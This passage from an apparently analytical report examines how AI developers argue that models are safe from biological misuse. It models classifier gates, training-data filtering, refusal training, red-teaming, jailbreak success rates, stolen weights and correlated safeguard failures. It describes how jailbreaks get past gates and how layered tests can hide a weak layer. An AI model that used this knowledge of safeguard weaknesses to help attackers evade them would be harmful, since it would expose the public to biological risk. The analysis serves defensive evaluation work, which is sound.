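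How much search can supply depends on what attackers lack. OpenAI suspects that one of the main obstacles for novices is learning practical laboratory skills, including things that people learn only by trying a procedure or knowing someone who has. A search engine is a poor source of such knowledge, but filtering the training data may not remove it either, because a model might learn much of it from ordinary laboratory text. Removal helps most with knowledge that is hard to look up and easy to separate from harmless biology. Together, Wei's objections imply that little of the dangerous knowledge about biological weapons meets both conditions. That may be right, but nobody has published a measurement.

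Web search also weakens knowledge removal when there is no classifier gate. Someone who steals the weights can connect the model to the web without a classifier checking the results. Even perfect data filtering would then withhold only what the model could neither find online nor infer. The risk of theft is still a good reason to filter, but a weaker one than if the model could not look anything up.

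### What recent system cards rely on

Developers usually publish a system card with a major model, describing its abilities, tests and safeguards. In recent cards, they do not argue that their models lack dangerous knowledge. Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for models that could help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 for models that could help with new kinds. It treated both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 as CB-1. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but this was much less clear than for earlier models, and it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

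OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the model in the company's High category for biology and chemistry, partly as a precaution. High means a model can give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. Because the card treats the model as having this capability, its safety claim is a gating argument.

Both companies describe how they filter their training text in general terms only. Anthropic mentions deduplication and classification for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI mentions reducing personal information for GPT-6 Astra. An unrelated test suggests that Astra knows a great deal about hazardous subjects. OpenAI used 400 WMDP questions to test whether the model could hide its abilities on request, and Astra scored 84.8% before it was told to hide its abilities.

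A model that refuses questions can score low on a test even if it knows the answers. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions about practical problems in making biological weapons. Astra scored 63.3%, compared with 80% for the experts' consensus answers, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted those questions as correct, the score rose to 90%. A developer who wanted credit for knowledge removal would have to make the same correction, or test a version of the model without refusal training.

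OpenAI's protection against biological misuse begins with that training. A fast classifier then picks out conversations about biology, and a slower model reads those and blocks dangerous answers. For some higher-risk uses, a probe can also pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. The company reviews suspicious accounts and can ban them. It is less worried about one bad answer getting through, because it believes an attacker would need help at many steps of a project.

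OpenAI tried to reduce common causes of failure by training the refusals separately from the classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training can prevent some shared mistakes, but Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and still made some of the same ones. OpenAI does not report how often the refusals and the classifiers fail on the same request. It may be able to find out, since its outside testers could see which stage had blocked each attack.

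The published figures also show that multiplying results from different tests would be unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology prompts in an ordinary test, but to only 10.3% of jailbreaks that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra responded safely to 99.8% and 98.2%, respectively. Yet when SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, it refused only 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. A stack of safeguards cannot be weaker than one of its own layers on the same requests, but SecureBio used different requests and its own view of what counts as dangerous. Its researchers have also noted that some of the answers they count as failures are much riskier than others.

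Other models do better on this test. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts by combining safeguards inside and outside the model. Astra refused more high-risk prompts than Sol, which refused 66%, but it also allowed fewer harmless requests (95.3%, down from 99%).

### Testing one layer at a time

The most informative evidence on a commercial model's combined safeguards comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI gave SecureBio some versions of the model with all the safeguards, one with the biological classifiers off, and one with neither the classifiers nor the trained refusals. These cover three of the four conditions in a two-by-two experiment on classifiers and refusal training, with refusal training in place of knowledge removal.

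In a test about evading biosecurity screening, every version with full safeguards refused the task. But an early version with the classifiers off rarely refused, unlike previous models. The classifiers must therefore have caused almost all of the refusals, and if a new jailbreak had got past them, the model would rarely have refused. Someone who tested only the complete system would have seen it refuse every time and assumed that both layers worked. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

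A developer could test knowledge removal in the same way, but measuring the effect of the classifier gate alone would also require the missing fourth system, which has the gate but no knowledge removal.

The table compares the main documents.

| Document | Knowledge removal | Gate | Claim | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Weapons text filtered out of experimental models | None | Filtering reduces harmful knowledge and keeps useful abilities | WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8% |
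| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Unconfirmed | Part of the ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 uplift not ruled out, so stronger safeguards needed | Uplift trials, expert red-teaming and biology tests |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | Filtering in general terms | Same protections as Claude Opus 5 | Treated as CB-1 | Summaries of safety tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Filtering in general terms | Two-stage monitor and probes | Safeguards sufficient for public release | Refusal rates, red-teaming and SecureBio's test |

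Anthropic said in May 2026 that catastrophic risks from releasing Claude Opus 4.8 "remain low given our current mitigations". OpenAI said in July that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 were meant to "sufficiently minimize" the risks. Neither statement includes a probability of misuse or the share of the risk reduction that comes from each safeguard. Omitting these figures avoids false precision, but an outsider cannot tell how much worse a safeguard would have to become before the company changed its conclusion.

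### What companies choose to publish

A system card is good evidence of what a company says it has deployed, but weaker evidence that the safeguards are good enough, because the company chooses the tests and which results to publish. OpenAI based its decision on Astra partly on an internal safeguards report, and its public summary leaves out details that might help attackers. This secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from knowing whether OpenAI measured joint failures and kept the result private.

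Google has published less in at least one case. Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google's brief 2025 account of its tests on Gemini 3 Pro often mentioned a test without giving the result. Anthropic did the same in several places in a 150-page document. Kramár and colleagues' detailed account of Google DeepMind's probes partly fills the gap, but it evaluates a method and does not argue that a particular model is safe to release.

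Outside testers reduce the problem but do not remove it. SecureBio found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI then fixed, which is a good sign. But SecureBio had 18 days from first access to final report, and it could test only the versions OpenAI supplied.

The lack of known disasters adds little evidence that the safeguards work. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten serious attackers try to misuse a model in a year, that the safeguards fail against 30% of them, and that one in ten of those who get help causes harm that investigators trace to the model. The chance of a year without a known case is 74%. If the safeguards failed against only 1% of attackers, it would be 99%. A year without a known case is therefore only about a third more likely with the 1% failure rate than with the 30% rate.

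## Turning both kinds of evidence into one risk estimate

Refusal rates and quiz scores describe an AI system, but risk also depends on how many people try to cause harm, how long they persist and how much the model improves their chances. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues uses these quantities to turn tests of a gated service into a risk estimate, but it assumes a capable model and doesn't cover knowledge removal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) treats safety cases based on a model's inability to cause harm separately from those based on safeguards. Partial knowledge removal combined with a classifier gate doesn't fit fully into either category, so a developer who wants to count both in the risk estimate has to extend Clymer and colleagues' method.

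### From red-team hours to expected harm

The attackers in this safety case are novices with less than $30,000 to spend. A misuse attempt means spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. The developer sets a limit on the extra harm it will accept per year, then works through these steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers what a novice would need to ask.
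2. A red team tries to get useful answers to them, in any order and with any wording. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). The result for each red-teamer is a curve of requests answered against hours spent.
3. The developer tests some safeguards separately. Real account bans would keep interrupting the red team, so the developer only tells red-teamers when the service would have banned them, and adds time to their totals. A second team finds out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.
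4. The developer merges and extrapolates the curves to estimate E(r), the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards.
5. An uplift model converts this delay into expected harm.
6. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimate is below the limit. The red team keeps working after release, and if the estimate starts heading for the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

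The uplift model starts with p(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends t days on it:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × average of p(t)

The developer averages over the different amounts of time that attackers are willing to spend, once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference between the two averages is the assistant's uplift.

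The gate appears in the model as a delay. A novice who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days for r requests. With the gate, the same progress takes longer:

p_gated(r/Q + E(r)) = p_open(r/Q)

An attacker who gets all r answers has the same chance of success as before, but fewer attackers persist that long.

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the risk model's assumptions are false, but think a developer can choose conservative enough figures to compensate. One assumption is that attempts are independent, although a jailbreak that spreads online would help many attackers at once. The method also suits only slow plans, because a month is too long to respond to an attacker who needs just a few answers.

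### Where removal would enter

Clymer and colleagues explain how their model could include measures outside the AI service, such as better-protected infrastructure. These would lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, or the harm it does, without making the gate slower to get past. Knowledge removal could be included in a similar way. It lowers p_open because an attacker who gets past the gate receives less useful answers.

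Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of every 100 attempts last at least 50 days, and five of those last at least 150 days. An attacker needs 50 days to get everything useful out of an unprotected model, and the gate adds 100 days. Full help raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points if it comes from the original model and by four if it comes from the cleaned model.

| Safeguards | Attempts that get full help | Extra successes per 100 attempts |
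|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4.0 |
| Gate alone | 5 | 0.5 |
| Removal alone | 40 | 1.6 |
| Both | 5 | 0.2 |

The gate cuts the extra successes to an eighth, removal cuts them to two-fifths, and both together cut them to a twentieth, the product of the two fractions. The fractions multiply because the gate delays all kinds of help equally. If the help that survives removal instead looked like ordinary biology, the gate would let it through without delay. With the gate and the original model, 35 attempts would then get four points of help and five would get all ten, which makes 1.9 extra successes. With the gate and the cleaned model there would be 1.6, so removal would prevent only about a sixth of the extra successes that the gate allows, instead of three-fifths.

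Removal could also give the developer more time to repair a broken gate. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak appearing after release, and assumed that the assistant would then behave as if it had no safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the limit. A cleaned model would still lack some of the knowledge after such a jailbreak. In the invented example, extra successes would rise towards 4.0 per 100 attempts with the original model but only towards 1.6 with the cleaned one. If the limit were 2.0, only the original model would cross it, so only its developer would have a deadline for the repair. A safety case could count this as a benefit of partial removal, even if removal added little protection while the gate was working.

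The risk model assumes that attackers ask a protected assistant the same questions, in the same order, as they would ask an unprotected one. This is less plausible once knowledge has been removed from the assistant, because attackers can paste in papers and ask for explanations. The request set would have to include requests like these, and the red team would need time to look for suitable papers.

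### Counting removal twice

A developer usually has only one model in service, so it naturally tests the gate in front of that model. If knowledge has already been removed from the model, the result includes the benefit of removal. Suppose a red team gets useful help on 10 of 1,000 requests. This 1% is the failure rate of the gate and removal combined, because the other 990 requests include some that passed the gate but got a useless answer. If the developer treats it as the gate's failure rate alone and multiplies it by removal's failure rate of 20%, it counts removal twice and reports a risk of 0.2% instead of 1%.

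The same mistake can happen in the uplift model, where it is harder to notice. Red-teamers waste hours on questions that a cleaned model cannot answer, so removal lengthens the measured delay if graders compare the answers with the original model's. If the developer also uses the cleaned model's lower success curve, removal counts twice. Whether it counts once depends on both choices:

| Graders compare answers with | Original model's success curve | Cleaned model's success curve |
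|---|---|---|
| The original model's answers | Removal counts once | Removal counts twice |
| The cleaned model's answers without the gate | Removal does not count | Removal counts once |

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) avoid this kind of error in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* by leaving out any step of an attack that could fail only for reasons an earlier step already covers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and sometimes dropped the step of evading a target's defences because their estimates for other steps already allowed for it.

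### Testing the whole system or combining scores

Testing the assembled system avoids double counting and the need to estimate φ. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined separate scores, they got lower attack success rates than the assembled stacks actually had. But a test of the whole system applies to only one version of each safeguard, so its result no longer holds if the developer retrains the gate after a new jailbreak. The test also does not show how much of the protection came from removal.

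Separate scores for the gate and for knowledge removal are easier to update, and they can be multiplied safely if removal is scored only on requests that got past the gate. The product then always equals the joint failure rate. Evaluators can measure removal's failure rate on these requests by trying successful jailbreaks on the cleaned model with the gate off. If the gate fails on 5% of requests and the cleaned model gives useful help on 40% of those, the joint rate is 2%, whether or not the two safeguards' failures are correlated.

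When a gate works well, red-teamers find few jailbreaks to use in further tests. Clymer and colleagues discuss this problem for tests of vulnerability patching, which means retraining the safeguards to block newly discovered attacks. They suggest making several variants of each jailbreak and giving them to different red-teamers. The same variants could provide more trials of knowledge removal. But 50 variants of one jailbreak are much weaker evidence than 50 separate discoveries, so the developer should report both the number of variants and the number of separate jailbreaks.

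### One estimate for two routes

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes the claim that nobody outside the company is likely to be both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. That claim does not cover people who have stolen the weights, but a combined claim should.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of misuse attempts go through the monitored service and 5% use stolen weights. On the service, the gate fails on 5% of attempts and removal fails on 20%. With stolen weights, the gate always fails, and removal fails on 60% of attempts because the attacker can fine-tune the model. The table shows how many of 1,000 attempts get useful help.

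| Safeguards | Service (950 attempts) | Stolen weights (50 attempts) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate alone | 47.5 | 50 | 97.5 (9.75%) |
| Removal alone | 190 | 30 | 220 (22%) |
| Both, if failures on the service are independent | 9.5 | 30 | 39.5 (3.95%) |
| Both, if failures on the service overlap fully | 47.5 | 30 | 77.5 (7.75%) |

If the failures overlap fully, removal fails on every attempt that gets past the gate. It then stops no additional attempts on the service, but it still stops 20 of the 50 attempts with stolen weights. Compared with the gate alone, adding removal prevents about a fifth of the successful attempts if the failures overlap fully and about three-fifths if they are independent.

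Multiplying the two overall rates, 9.75% and 22%, gives 2.1%, which is too low even if the safeguards fail independently on the service. The developer has to combine the rates within each route and then add the results.

Nobody knows the real share of attempts that would use stolen weights, so the developer should vary it:

| Share with stolen weights | Gate alone | Removal alone | Both, independent | Both, full overlap |
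|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 5.95% | 20.4% | 1.59% | 5.55% |
| 5% | 9.75% | 22% | 3.95% | 7.75% |
| 20% | 24% | 28% | 12.8% | 16% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 40% | 30.5% | 32.5% |

If nobody has the weights, the value of removal depends entirely on how much its failures overlap with the gate's, but this overlap hardly matters if half of attempts use stolen weights. Removal alone becomes better than the gate alone once more than about 27% of attempts use stolen weights.

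Which improvement helps most also depends on how much the failures overlap. With a 5% share and independent failures, halving the gate's failure rate would cut the total from 3.95% to about 3.5%, while halving removal's failure rate against thieves would cut it to about 2.5%. With full overlap, halving the gate's failure rate helps more, cutting the total from 7.75% to about 5.4%, while halving removal's failure rate against thieves would cut it only to about 6.3%.

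These calculations leave out attackers who switch routes. If one in ten of the people whom the two safeguards stop on the service later gets hold of the weights, and the failures are independent, that adds about 94 attempts, of which about 56 succeed. The total then rises from 39.5 to about 96 per 1,000. With the gate alone, all the attackers who switched would succeed, and the total would be about 188 per 1,000. A single thief who posted the weights online could make switching easy for everyone, so a low share of attackers using the weights today is weak evidence about the share next year.

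### How risk models treat dependence

Most published models of AI misuse would not help a developer choose between 3.95% and 7.75%. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and found that most current models assume their parameters are independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". One reason is that accounting for correlations takes a lot of work. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten has 45. Jackson and colleagues consider this a strong reason to use few parameters.

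Murray, Barrett and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying how often attacks begin, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. They represent the attack as a Bayesian network, in which something that affects several steps, such as the attacker's skill, can be a common parent of those steps. They also mention copulas, formulas for joining separate probabilities with a chosen amount of dependence, but leave them out to keep the model simple. They accept that their model ignores the obvious possibility that more people will attack if attacks become more likely to succeed.

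A practical way to model removal and a gate is to give their failures a common parent, such as attacker skill. Suppose that a tenth of attackers are skilled. The gate fails against 32% of them and removal against 65%, while against the rest the gate fails 2% of the time and removal 15%. The overall failure rates are still 5% and 20%. If the failures are independent within each group, both safeguards fail on 2.35% of attempts, instead of the 1% expected if they were independent overall, and nearly nine-tenths of those failures involve skilled attackers. Using 2.35% in the two-route example gives a total of about 5.2%, between the independent and fully overlapping results. A developer could estimate these rates by testing the safeguards against amateurs and experts separately, which is easier than estimating a correlation directly.

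The cyber models by Murray, Quarks and colleagues cover nine kinds of attack. For each step of an attack, experts estimate the chance of success given that the previous step succeeded, so the chances can be multiplied without assuming independence. The models include neither removal nor a gate because they assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. A developer could account for these safeguards by adding two steps, getting past the gate and then getting useful help from what the AI still knows.

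Jackson and colleagues also describe a proposed Bayesian network that includes defences among its nodes. Networks of this kind cannot represent feedback loops without extensions, so it would be hard to use them to model attackers who change route after a refusal. Frequently updating a simple model may be more realistic than building one that predicts every reaction. Many current risk models cover only some of the ways to cause harm, so their totals are closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate. This is a serious problem for a safety case, which is supposed to give an upper bound on risk.

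### How much the model helps in the first place

All the percentages so far measure how often attackers get help. To estimate harm from them, a developer also has to know how much that help improves an attacker's chances of success, and the best available evidence leaves this very uncertain.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading AI models of the time, with the safety classifiers turned off. Of the people with AI models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks that made up the main test, compared with 6.6% of those without.

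The models may still have helped. Only nine people completed the core tasks, and the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the low rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

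Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 attempts would succeed without AI, and that the estimate for a typical task applies to a whole attempt. Full help would add about four successes at the central estimate, or about 16 at the top of the range. If attackers get that help on 3.95% of attempts, the model adds about 0.17 successes at the central estimate. If they get it on 7.75%, it adds about 1.3 at the top of the range. Uncertainty about uplift changes the answer by a factor of almost four, and uncertainty about overlap changes it by a factor of two.

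Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and many participants did not use them as effectively as they could have. Two-fifths of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. AI may help much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Most of those with AI also said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards. Knowledge removal might therefore matter more for planning an attack than for laboratory work, since it targets knowledge that people can write down.

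A similar trial could measure the effect of removal directly by giving a third group a model with the knowledge removed. It would need about 430 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 10% to 5%. Tracking how far people get would probably require fewer participants than counting how many finish.

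Laboratory success is also only one stage of an attack. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a new trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The forecasters' median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so they did not expect risk to rise in proportion to laboratory skill. They had overestimated success with AI in the real trial, predicting a rate of 27%, so their risk estimate also warrants caution.

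*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the remaining stages for individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Its six parameters are the number of people of each type, the share who could make a virus, the share whom the authorities would stop, the share who would try, the chance that an attack spreads, and the number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimates that AI good enough to coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning could raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, before any safeguards. The range around the 1.0% estimate is 0.15% to 13%, a factor of almost 90.

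Such wide ranges make any absolute claim about risk fragile. Comparisons between safeguards are more reliable, because the same uncertain uplift multiplies every row of the two-route table and cancels out when rows are compared. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest that agreement between models about which measure works best may matter more than an accurate total. A developer could therefore more easily defend a claim that removal prevents at least a fifth of the successes that remain with the gate in place than a claim about deaths per year, though that fifth still depends on the share of attackers with stolen weights.

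Experts can also judge a whole package of measures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza. With closed weights, protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%. Judging the measures together avoids multiplying separate scores, but it does not show how much each one contributed, and this package did not include knowledge removal.

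### A template for reporting a combined claim

A combined claim should state the estimated risk and the confidence in that estimate separately. As Barrett and colleagues point out, a developer can choose between a strong claim with low confidence and a weaker claim with higher confidence, so readers need both. The template below uses the figures from the two-route example and adds further invented entries where the example has none.

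| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over the next year, attackers get useful help from this model on at most 8% of misuse attempts |
| Confidence | 80%, from a panel that included outside reviewers |
| One attempt | A novice spends at least two weeks on one route to biological harm |
| Routes | 95% through the service and 5% with stolen weights; the claim fails if the second share passes about 5.4% |
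| Gate alone | Fails on 5% of service attempts, tested in front of the original model |
| Removal alone | Fails on 20% of service attempts, including those where users supply papers, and on 60% with the weights after a stated amount of fine-tuning |
| Both together | Not yet tested, so the total assumes full overlap (7.75%); it would be 3.95% if failures on the service were independent |
| Baseline for grading | The original model's answers, for both safeguards; removal counts once |
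| Help without safeguards | Result and range from a trial with this model, or a statement that nobody has run one |
| Shared assumptions | One threat model and one request set; separate graders and red teams |
| False alarms | Share of legitimate biology requests that the complete system refuses or answers badly |
| When the claim expires | After six months, or at once if the weights leak, a universal jailbreak appears, or the service adds fine-tuning or new search tools |
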